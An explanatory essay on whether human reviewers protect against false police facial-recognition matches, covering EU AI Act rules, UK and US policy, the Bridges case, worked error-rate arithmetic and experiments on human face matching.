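Article 5 of the Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. National law must also allow these uses.

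Under Article 5(3), a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The paragraph also prohibits decisions based solely on the system's output if they would have an adverse legal effect on a person.

These two requirements guard against different dangers. The judge decides whether a search is necessary and proportionate before the system has flagged anyone, so only the second requirement addresses mistaken identity.

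Article 26(10) contains similar rules for searches with stored images, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. To use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person, the police need permission from a judicial or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They may not run untargeted searches without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they must record each use in the police file.

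However, the police do not need permission when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect, if they rely on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the crime. Searching a database for the face of a burglar caught on a shop's camera, the most ordinary kind of police search, seems to fall under this exception. The permission rule would matter more when investigators already have a suspect and want to trace that person through hours of footage.

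Article 26(10) repeats the ban on adverse legal decisions based solely on the output, and the word "solely" is ambiguous in both places. On one reading, a decision is no longer based solely on the output once a trained operator has confirmed the match. The older data protection rules use the word in this sense. On the other reading, the police need evidence beyond the match, because the operator has only looked again at the same two faces. Requiring such corroboration would protect people much better, but the text does not clearly do so.

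Most of these rules are also not yet in force. The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to biometric systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers biometrics and notes that the amendment clarified a grace period for existing systems. The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply if they were on the market before the high-risk rules began to apply. Until December 2027, police who search stored images have to follow the Law Enforcement Directive's limits on automated decisions, but not the AI Act's rules on human confirmation.

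### Britain: guidance now, legislation later

Britain has no equivalent statute. Its police rely on common law powers, general legislation on data protection, equality and human rights, and guidance from the College of Policing. The guidance requires a superintendent to authorise live facial recognition in writing. In an emergency, a force's policy may let an inspector authorise it, but a superintendent must be told as soon as practicable and decide whether the deployment should continue. Like the judge under Article 5(3), the superintendent decides on the operation and not on any particular match, but the superintendent works for the police and the judge does not.

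For the match itself, the guidance relies on trained staff and the ordinary law of arrest. Officer-initiated searches are the least protected, because one officer handles every step. The ICO, the data protection regulator, points out in its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that these officers have a lot of discretion and often little information. It suggests that they may need authorisation from somebody more senior or better qualified. That second person would approve the search but would not check its result.

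The government now plans to legislate for police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police use would have to be intelligence-led and proportionate, and the technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender or race. A statutory code of practice would contain more detailed rules.

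The announcement contains no specific rule that a person must confirm a match, and it mentions a human check only in Basu's endorsement. The required tests apply to the technology, and the announcement does not mention testing the officers who review its results. Such rules could still appear in the code of practice or in the Police Reform Bill, which the government has not yet put before Parliament.

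William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. In *Home Office Consultation*, he asked for the law to state that human operators keep "substantive oversight" and are explicitly accountable, because people can become over-reliant on technology and stop questioning it. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the government's plans but asks what meaningful oversight will look like in practice. He also reports that forces worked differently during recent live deployments, so a general promise that an officer decides may mean different things in different places.

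### The United States: a lead and nothing more

American police departments' policies often treat a match as a tip. Under the New York Police Department's 2020 procedure, each probe goes to a specialist unit, where trained investigators examine the candidates that the software returns and check the background of anyone they select. Colleagues and a supervisor then review the choice. The detective on the case receives a "possible match", which is only an investigative lead. It does not establish probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest or a search warrant, so the detective has to investigate further.

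On paper, this comes closer than the European rules to meeting the conditions for useful oversight. Specialists do the comparison, several people review it, and the policy requires more than a match. But the later reviewers know which candidate their colleague chose, so their opinions are not fully independent. A "lead only" policy also does not specify what the further investigation must produce.

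Often the detective puts the candidate's photograph in a line-up with several others, and an eyewitness picks it out. This may add little corroboration, because the software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit. Even an innocent candidate is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do, and the witness may be honestly reporting a resemblance the police already knew about.

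In 2024, when Detroit settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. Under Washington State law, a face recognition result cannot be the only basis for probable cause, but adding a line-up might satisfy that rule.

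Calling a match a lead can also make it harder to challenge. If prosecutors rely on a witness and never mention the search, the defence may not learn how the police came to suspect the defendant. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey police got a possible match from the New York department, and witnesses then picked out the suspect's photograph. Prosecutors resisted handing over details of the software and the search, but an appeals court ordered them to disclose these because the defence needed them to test the identification.

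### What the Court of Appeal said about a human failsafe

The most important British ruling on this subject concerned a live facial recognition system that already had a human check. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after walking past its cameras in Cardiff. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the force's use of the system unlawful, partly because it had not met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions may contribute to discrimination.

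South Wales Police had never verified, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The force pointed out that officers acted on a match only after two people, including at least one police officer, had decided to do so.

The judges accepted that human oversight was an important safeguard but held that it did not fulfil the duty, for two reasons. The duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions, so the force had to investigate the risk of bias whether or not its staff would have prevented any harm. People also make mistakes, especially in identification, and criminal courts have long warned juries that an honest and convincing witness can identify the wrong person.

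The court found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias, but did not find that the software was biased. Wilding and Boffey reported that police chiefs went back to a lower threshold after learning of the national database's uneven error rates. By the reasoning in *Bridges*, those chiefs could not meet the equality duty just by saying that trained operators check the results.

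The court also held that the legal framework left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. This is a difficulty for anyone who regards human discretion as a safeguard in itself. However, the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the force's use of the system was disproportionate.

### Whether a weak check is worse than none

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American technology policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 policies from around the world and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. It argues that the policies also give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial tools, since a person will supposedly correct the errors, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for bad outcomes to that person.

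Something like this could easily happen after a false match. The software company can say that it supplied only a possible match, and the police force can say that its officer made the decision. The officer had perhaps a few seconds to decide and did not choose the software, the threshold or the watchlist. Webster's proposal to make human operators explicitly accountable could make this worse unless the law also held their superiors accountable.

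Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the tool. Britain's planned bias tests would partly meet these requirements, but they would not show whether the human reviewers can do their job.

Defenders of human oversight have two decent replies to Green's argument. Much of the evidence behind it concerns scores that predict behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas an officer can often check a match on the spot. The law also sometimes holds the organisation responsible. In England, a chief constable is liable for an officer's unlawful arrest, and in *Bridges* the court held the force itself responsible for failing to investigate bias. These replies work better for a street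 encounter than for an operator at a screen, who cannot question the candidate.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine the AI Act's approach to over-reliance in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness does not necessarily change what people do. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act places this duty on the provider, although the bias depends heavily on how the deployer organises the work. A provider can design a screen that does not push operators towards agreement, but it cannot control how many alerts a police force gives them in a shift.

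Enforcing such a duty would be difficult because it is hard to tell why an operator confirmed a false match. The operator may have deferred to the software, or may have studied two very similar faces and made an honest mistake, and even the operator may not know which. A regulator could give many operators the same pairs of faces with and without the software's answer, but this would show only whether operators as a group tend to defer to the software, not what caused a particular decision.

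Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for the results. A law could also avoid the problem of proof by regulating the conditions under which operators work. It is much easier to establish whether an operator saw the similarity score first, or had forty alerts to review in an hour, than what the operator was thinking.

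Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul De Hert reach a similar position from data protection law in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2023). They regard human intervention as part of an organisation's own accountability, so the organisation has to plan for it rather than leave it to whoever is at the end of the process. For a police force, this would mean deciding before deployment who reviews matches, what information they see and how anyone will know if they are failing. Lazcoz and De Hert object to treating human review as a substitute for governance, which it depends on to work, but not to human review itself.

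### Uses that good review would not justify

Some critics would object to live facial recognition even if reviewers never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on live use, with the EU's restrictions as the minimum. The British campaign group starts from the principle that people do not have to identify themselves to the police unless they are suspected of something, whereas a live system checks everybody who passes. An officer who correctly rejects a false alert can prevent a wrongful stop, but by then the system has already scanned everyone else.

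Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, argues in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* that the use of face recognition is a disproportionate interference with people's rights "in and of itself". It wants broad prohibitions on live use by public and private bodies. Gikay (2026) cites Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray as supporters of a moratorium, and lists the barrister Matthew Ryder among those who favour a blanket prohibition in public spaces, but Ryder's 2022 review recommended suspending live use until Parliament had created a legal framework for it.

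The government replies that the intrusion is small for most people, because the system immediately deletes the image of anyone who does not match. It also points to public support. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, 88% thought it at least sometimes acceptable for the police to use live facial recognition against crime, and 8% thought it never acceptable. But that 88% includes 29% who chose only "sometimes", so the survey supports limiting the technology as well as using it. A majority also cannot settle whether the police should scan people they do not suspect of anything.

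The disagreement is therefore partly about what a safeguard should prevent. Human review is meant to prevent mistaken identity, and better reviewers would make a live system more accurate but no less intrusive. Critics who care most about intrusion focus on the earlier decision of whether to switch the cameras on. If Parliament allows exceptions to a ban, Statewatch wants an independent body to approve or refuse each request, a decision that the current guidance gives to a superintendent.

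## How much a human check can add, in numbers

A reviewer is a safeguard only if he or she is more likely to reject a false match than a true one. How much this improves the results depends on how accurate the software is and what share of the people it examines are wanted. The worked examples below use illustrative round numbers, not measured ones, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### The odds that an approved alert is right

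The calculation is easiest with odds. If a system raises 16 true alerts and 10 false ones, the odds that any one of them is right are 16 to 10, or 1.6, which means that 62% are right. Odds are convenient because each stage of the process multiplies them:

**Odds that an approved alert is right = odds before the scan × (system's hit rate ÷ its false match rate) × (share of true alerts the reviewer passes ÷ share of false alerts the reviewer passes)**

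The odds before the scan are the ratio of watchlisted people to everyone else among those who walk past. The hit rate is the share of those watchlisted people the system flags. The false match rate here is the share of everyone else the system flags by mistake after comparing each person with the whole watchlist.

The ratio at the end measures the reviewer's contribution. A reviewer who approves every alert has a ratio of 1 and contributes nothing. A reviewer who decides by coin toss also has a ratio of 1, but looks much stricter because they reject half of the alerts. A police force therefore can't show that its reviewers are useful by reporting how often they overrule the system, because it has to know which alerts they overrule.

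### Twenty wanted people in a crowd

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist, so the odds that any one of them is on it are about 1 to 5,000 before the scan. The system catches 80% of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, which gives 16 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Although the system is 8,000 times more likely to flag someone on the watchlist than someone who isn't, more than a third of its alerts are wrong because so many more people are off the list than on it.

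| Who checks the alerts | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right | Wanted people missed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 10 | 62% | 4 |
| Reviewer who passes 90% of true and 30% of false alerts | 14.4 | 3 | 83% | 5.6 |
| Reviewer who passes 90% of true and 80% of false alerts | 14.4 | 8 | 64% | 5.6 |
| Two independent reviewers, each passing 90% and 30% | 13 | 0.9 | 94% | 7 |
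| A 90% and 30% reviewer, and a colleague who copies the answer | 14.4 | 3 | 83% | 5.6 |

The fractions are averages over many such days. The lenient reviewer hardly improves on the software and loses as many true matches as the stricter one. Two independent reviewers almost eliminate the false alerts, but the police then miss about a third of the wanted people who walk past. A second reviewer who copies the first passes everything the first passed, so the ratio is 1.

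Whether a human check is worth the true matches it loses depends on how accurate the alerts were to begin with. The Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2024–25 were much more accurate than those in the example, with 2,067 true and only 10 false. A reviewer who passed 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones would have stopped 7 false alerts and dismissed about 207 true ones. A force with this record might reasonably tell its staff to reject only obvious mismatches, but more of the rare false alerts would then get through.

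The opposite problem arises when almost nobody in the crowd is wanted. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that when a condition is rare enough, even a very accurate test produces more false positives than true ones. Its example is the police cameras at a 2017 football final in Cardiff. In February 2026 the UK's Border Force scanned thousands of ferry passengers between Dublin and Holyhead against a watchlist of 6,535 suspected immigration offenders and got no matches, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. If nobody on the watchlist is on board, any alert a reviewer approves is wrong, however good the reviewer is.

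A longer watchlist can also produce more false matches. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the chance that a search for someone who is not on the list produces a false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the chance that a single comparison produces one and *N* is the number of people on the list. When this chance is small, it is about *N* × *f*. A casino that looks for 500 known cheats, with a one-in-a-million chance of error per comparison, would wrongly flag about 1 visitor in 2,000, or five a day if 10,000 people visit. With ten times as many names, it would have about ten times as many false alerts unless it raised the match threshold. Some algorithms, however, keep the rate roughly constant as the list grows.

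Whether a longer watchlist makes the average alert less reliable depends on who is added. Suppose the list in the crowd example grows tenfold. If the added people are as likely to walk past as those already listed, the system will raise about 160 true and 100 false alerts, and 62% will be correct, as before. If the added people all live in another part of the country and don't walk past, there will still be 16 true alerts but 100 false ones, and only 14% will be correct. Even the stricter reviewer would raise that only to 32%. Whoever compiles the watchlist can therefore undo most of what the reviewer achieves by adding people who are unlikely to walk past.

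### Why the software's mistakes are hard for people too

Using the formula correctly requires the share of *real* false alerts that the reviewer passes. A test with ordinary pairs of strangers will probably underestimate this share. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which members of the public who saw no computer verdict accepted 69% of the pairs that showed one person and 14% of the pairs that showed two. The ratio is about 5, better than the stricter reviewer's ratio of 3 in the crowd example. But modern commercial algorithms made no mistakes on these pairs, so the test included none of the false alerts that a reviewer would have to catch.

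A false alert reaches the reviewer only because the software found two strangers unusually similar. Barragan and colleagues point out that developers often test commercial algorithms at a setting that allows one false match per million comparisons, and that strangers who match at that setting are likely to share the features people notice as well. People are not good at comparing unfamiliar faces anyway. Mueller (2024) reports in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* that their average accuracy is often only 70–80%.

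Identical twins are the extreme case because they often score above even strict thresholds. In a search without a threshold, a twin of the person in the probe would typically rank first or second on the candidate list. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, estimate that a database of about 12 million American custody photographs contains hundreds of thousands of people who are twins.

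However, Grother thinks people may do better than software with twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough. They may also be better at ruling someone out, because they can find a small feature, such as a mole, that appears in only one picture. A low similarity score isn't enough to rule someone out, since it may result from two different faces or just a bad photograph. But this advantage depends on sharp images and time to study them, and a live operator may have neither.

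People probably add more when the software has missed a match. A face mask, an injury or bad lighting can lower the score for two images of the same person, and a human reviewer can often see what went wrong. Barragan and colleagues suspect that earlier research found such large benefits from combining people with algorithms mainly because the people corrected such errors. An officer at a passport gate can correct them because the gate refers rejected travellers to the desk. A live police system discards every pair below the threshold, so the only errors its reviewers see are false matches, which are the hardest for them to catch.

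Two reviewers can also make the same mistake even if they work separately. In the crowd example, the first reviewer lets through three of the ten false alerts, and these are likely to be the closest look-alikes. A second reviewer who passes 30% of those three would raise the share of approved alerts that are right from 83% to 94%, but one who passes 80% would raise it to only 84%. Even if the AI Act's two-person rule prevents copying, it can't make the two reviewers' errors statistically independent.

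A check that doesn't rely on the face is more promising. Suppose an officer asks flagged people for identification, and this clears 95% of those wrongly flagged but also 5% of those who are wanted. The check keeps 95% of the wanted people and 5% of the others, a ratio of 19. If it follows one strict reviewer, 99% of the remaining alerts are right.

### When the right person is not on the list

In a retrospective search, the reviewer chooses one of several candidates or nobody. Suppose police run 1,000 searches without a threshold, and the right person appears on 360 of the candidate lists. The reviewers pick the right person from 252 of these lists, a wrong person from 36 and nobody from 72. The other 640 lists contain only wrong people, and the reviewers pick someone from 160 of them. That makes 448 leads, of which 252 (56%) are right.

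These reviewers are not especially careless. When the right person is on the list and they pick somebody, they are correct seven times out of eight. They also reject three quarters of the lists that contain only strangers. But those lists are so common that the quarter they don't reject accounts for 160 of the 196 wrong leads.

If *p* is the share of lists that include the right person, the odds that a lead is right are 0.70*p* ÷ (0.10*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)). The result varies enormously with *p*, even though the reviewers' skill stays the same:

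| Lists that include the right person | Leads that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 85% |
| 36% | 56% |
| 10% | 23% |

A police force seldom knows which row applies to it. The person in the probe image may never have been arrested, or the image may be so poor that the software ranks him too low to appear on the candidate list. If the case stays unsolved, nobody learns which of these happened.

It is also harder to recognize that the suspect is missing from a candidate list than to find them when they are on it. The true match often looks visibly better than the other candidates, but without it the operator has nothing better to compare the closest lookalike with. An operator who expects the suspect to be on file may then choose that lookalike.

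A threshold can stop many of these lists from reaching the reviewer, as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's test. Suppose a threshold in the example above removed three quarters of the 640 lists of strangers and a tenth of the other 360. Then 76% of leads would be right if the reviewers did as well as before on the remaining lists. They probably wouldn't, because the strangers still on those lists would be the most convincing.

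The threshold also has to stay fixed. Grother illustrates the approach of Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, with a search that returns nothing at a threshold of 45. The investigator may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads. This may find a suspect the first search missed because the photograph was bad, but if the person is not in the database, it replaces a correct "not found" with two strangers whom someone has to reject.

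### What NIST's tests show about pictures and databases

Image quality affects the results much more than database size does. In NIST's tests up to 2021, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches using good portraits and a database of 12 million people. With pictures from self-service kiosks for registered travellers, error rates were often above 20% even for the more accurate algorithms, although the database for that test was only 1.6 million, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the software vendor Neurotechnology's page on its test results. Grother and colleagues found that misses generally rose slowly as a database grew, and that up to 18 years of ageing mattered considerably more than growth to 12 million people.

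Those searches for the top candidate used no score threshold. When NIST set one that allowed a false match in only 1 of every 1,000 searches for people not on file, the two best algorithms missed 3–5% of the people they should have found, again with 12 million people on file. Raising the threshold further sharply increased misses, because the scores of twins and other look-alikes overlapped with those of old or poor photographs of the right person.

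The software has since improved. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports miss rates of 0.10–0.15% for several leading algorithms at the same false positive rate. It does not name the image set behind these figures, so the exact improvement since 2021 is unclear. In 2026, Grother reported using ten algorithms to search for his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others. They ranked it first, with high scores, even when the probe showed him in shadow or fully in profile, but most or all of them still failed on a few of his pictures.

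He concludes that, apart from complications such as twins, a search with a leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is on file, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. Better software can work with older photographs and poorer images, but it can't find someone who isn't on file.

Fingerprint searches can be similarly accurate. In NIST's new test, an algorithm from Tech5 missed 0.1% of people at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower when searching 1.6 million index-finger images, according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*. These prints were taken deliberately, so they are easier to match than a smudged partial print from a crime scene.

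Poor face images cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that very small faces, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores between different people. He also shows that the rates of both errors rise as the head turns away from the camera.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups, which an average rate hides. For one 2023 algorithm at a single threshold, Grother reports a false match in about 1 of 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35, but in about 1 of 72 between Nigerian women over 65. If the system in the crowd example wrongly flagged members of one group ten times as often, and the same proportion of them were wanted, only 14% of the alerts about that group would be right before review and 32% after it.

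A bad camera can worsen every part of the formula at once, except the odds before the scan. Suppose the system in the crowd example catches only half of the 20 wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others. The reviewer, looking at the same blurred faces, approves 80% of the true alerts and 60% of the false ones. Only 21% of the approved alerts are right, compared with 83% before.

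## Experiments on how well people compare faces

The crowd example used invented figures for the reviewer, who passed 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people actually compare faces. In a typical experiment, people look at pairs of photographs, about half of which show the same person, and say whether each pair matches. The experimenters know the right answers, which a police force often doesn't, so they can count separately how often people mistake two strangers for one person and how often they reject a genuine pair.

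The participants in these experiments did not see an algorithm's score or verdict, which might have swayed them, so the results show how well people compare faces on their own.

### Why strangers' faces are hard

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, note that people make surprisingly many errors when comparing strangers' faces, even when both photographs are good and date from the same day. Many people expect the task to be easy because they recognise their friends in almost any photograph. They can do this because they have seen those friends tired, laughing, badly lit and ten years younger, and so know how much each face varies. They don't know how much a stranger's face varies, so if the jaw looks wider in one picture, they can't easily tell whether the camera or the person is different.

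In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) asked 113 American adults from the general public to judge whether each of 80 pairs of faces showed the same person, with no time limit. The participants got 81.8% right, close to the 81.3% that people had scored on an older version of the test. They accepted 85% of the genuine pairs and 21% of the pairs of strangers as matches.

The same people then took the test twice more in the same sitting, which lasted 23 minutes on average. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they became more likely to say "same". By the third round they accepted 92% of the matching pairs and 31% of the non-matching pairs. The drift was much smaller in a second group, who took the test once a week. Seeing the same pairs again may explain some of it, though Carragher and Hancock connect it with a known effect of time spent on the task. An operator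 who checks alerts for a whole shift could drift in the same way, and overall accuracy would not show it.

### Passport officers at their own desks

White and colleagues tested whether professionals do better. Thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office judged whether students who came to their desks matched a photograph shown on a laptop for ten seconds. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs of other people and rejected 6% of the students' own.

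The officers passed 94% of true matches and 14% of false ones, which gives a ratio of 6.7 in the odds formula. That is better than the strict reviewer in the crowd example, but the test conditions were favorable. The valid photographs were only a few days old. The researchers picked each impostor's photograph from a group of 17 students of the same sex, whereas a police search can pick look-alikes from millions of faces.

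Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared photographs on a screen. Some of the photographs were two years old, and others came from the person's current passport or driving licence. Across both groups, people recognised only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and wrongly accepted 11% of the pairs that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but did slightly better in only one of the four conditions. On a standard face matching test, officers scored 79.2%, no better than the general public.

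The officers had been in the job for more than eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest that this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right. But accuracy varied widely between officers. Some made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

### Choosing from a list that software made

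Picking a face from a candidate list is harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used commercial software to search a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. For each probe photograph, the software returned the eight most similar faces. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the person in the probe. Participants saw the eight faces in random order, without scores, and had to pick out the person in the probe or say that the person was absent.

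In the first experiment, 36 students got 45.1% of the lists right when the probe showed an adult, 41.1% when it showed an adolescent and 39.0% when it showed a child. They would have scored 50% by answering "not there" every time.

The second experiment included 24 passport officers who used this software at work and seven specialist facial examiners, who compare faces in detail when the office suspects fraud. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The officers got 48.1% right and a group of 48 untrained people got 47.6%, although passport officers check an average of 60 such lists a day. The examiners got 69.1%.

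When the right person was on the list, the examiners picked the wrong face about 20 percentage points less often than the others did, but they picked nobody just as often. They also picked someone less often from lists that contained only strangers. Their advantage was therefore in rejecting look-alikes, which is the skill needed to guard against wrongful arrest. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only seven examiners.

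Part of the difficulty was age, since the two photographs of an adult were almost ten years apart on average. But that can't explain why people also did badly on lists that contained only strangers. White and colleagues say the task was hard because the software searches so many faces that it finds very close look-alikes. Participants did slightly better with non-white faces than with white ones, the reverse of what such studies usually find. This fits the explanation, because white people make up about three quarters of Australian passport holders, so the software probably had more chances to find a close look-alike for a white applicant. If that is right, a bigger database makes a search more powerful but also makes its results harder to check.

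White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark score to estimate how well the whole system works. In an official test, this software put the right face among the top eight in about 90% of searches, so software and reviewer together would find about 45% of the people on file. This is only a rule of thumb, because the participants' error rate also includes errors on lists without the right person, and newer software ranks faces much better.

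### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

The largest comparisons of expert groups involve forensic examiners, who are trained to compare faces feature by feature for criminal cases, and super-recognisers, who are naturally exceptional at recognising faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave both groups 20 pairs of faces chosen to be difficult. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues used another 20 pairs, taken from an international proficiency test for forensic laboratories.

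Participants in both studies rated how strongly each pair of faces seemed to show the same person or two different people. The researchers scored these ratings by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing different people, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

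| Group | Phillips and colleagues, median AUC | Towler and colleagues, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories answering as teams | – | 0.97 |
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Facial reviewers (trained for quicker checks) | 0.87 | – |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | – |
| Students or other novices | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Algorithms | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.88 (mean of ten) |

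The 2018 study's comparison between examiners and students is partly unfair to the students, who did the test in one session while everyone else had three months. The fingerprint examiners are a better comparison, since they also had three months and were used to careful forensic work. They still did clearly worse than the face specialists.

Every specialist group in the study by Phillips and colleagues included at least one person who scored below the median student. David White, one of the researchers, said in a statement from his university (UNSW, 2018) that this variation among specialists is a problem because courts commonly hear from just one examiner.

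Examiners and super-recognisers reach similar scores, but examiners take much longer. In the proficiency test, examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. In another test, super-recognisers did well after seeing a pair for two seconds. Examiners who had taken the same test in an earlier study were no better than students at two seconds and did better only when they had 30 seconds. An examiner's skill may therefore be of little use for judging a live alert before the person walks away.

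Super-recognisers' mistakes are also more dangerous than examiners' mistakes. Almost a third of their errors in the proficiency test were highly confident statements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of this kind. They called 9.1% of the pairs inconclusive, an answer that super-recognisers almost never gave. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at high confidence, while examiners used the whole scale.

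Towler and colleagues would have examiners give evidence in court and super-recognisers watch crowds and screen the results of database searches, where further investigation can often clear up a false match quickly. This is sensible if the further investigation takes place. But if an investigator treats a super-recogniser's confidence as proof, a stranger can become a suspect on the judgement of the people most inclined to say that two faces are the same.

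Algorithms have improved more than people have at comparing faces. In the 2018 study, the oldest algorithm, from 2015, did no better than a student, and the best, from 2017, did slightly better than the median examiner. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, warn that many studies in this field use methods that are now technically outdated. The new Home Office algorithm's perfect result in the National Physical Laboratory's test suggests that examiners and algorithms were closer to equal in 2017 than in 2026, at least when the pictures are good.

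A person can still improve on the results of a more accurate algorithm if the two make different mistakes. Towler and colleagues found signs of this in the proficiency test, where the pairs of strangers that people judged more alike tended to get lower similarity scores from the algorithms. The test had only seven pairs of strangers, too few to justify relying on this pattern in a police search.

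### Choosing better reviewers, and training them

Since people differ so much in how well they compare faces, an organisation could test its staff and give the work to those who score best. To measure the benefit of doing this, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave 114 students a battery of face tests and a candidate-list task with four faces per list, then repeated the list task with new faces a week later. Students who had scored at least one standard deviation above average on the first week's tests got 77.9% right in the second week, compared with 70.5% for the whole group.

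Most of this gain came from better rejection of strangers, so it matters more for innocent people than its size suggests, which Balsdon and colleagues call surprisingly modest. When the applicant was absent, the selected students reported a match 13.1% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the whole group. Their rate of correct matches differed less, at 78.1% compared with 74.5%. The rate of correct matches was therefore 6.0 times the rate of false matches for the selected students, and 3.6 times for the whole group.

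The best predictor of a student's score on the list task was their score on the same task a week earlier, ahead of the standard laboratory tests. This supports testing reviewers on the job they will do. Berlin's police have tried this, and Ramon and Vowels analysed 270 officers who had completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police images. Some of the wrong answers in the police tests were strangers whom an algorithm had mistaken for the target, so officers had to avoid the software's errors to score well.

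The 68 officers who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory did better as a group on all five police tests. But some officers who excelled with the police images had not qualified in the laboratory. The force had invited almost 18,000 officers, and the sample was far from typical because it consisted of the volunteers who finished everything. Ramon also advises the Berlin police and helped to develop their test. The group result agrees with *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures*, a 2025 comparison in which 32 super-recognisers beat 32 matched controls at matching, perceiving and remembering faces.

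Training has a weaker record, even though official accounts of police face searches emphasize the word "trained". Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested four courses that agencies were using. Two online courses of about an hour did not improve accuracy. Neither did a half-day course tested on 204 staff of an Australian government agency, although 93% of those who took it believed they had improved. A three-day course for a British police force produced small gains, and only on some tests.

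These results show that a certificate from a one-day course is not proof of competence, but they don't show that nobody can learn the skill. Forensic examiners have years of practice, feedback and mentoring, which a short course can't reproduce. People with a talent for faces may also be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. No experiment here separates the effect of experience from that of talent.

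### Averaging several people's answers

Combining independent judgements works better than most other remedies. When Carragher and Hancock averaged the ratings of three different people, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.5%. Averaging one person's three attempts gave only 84.0%. Combining different people's ratings helps because they tend to make mistakes on different pairs of faces.

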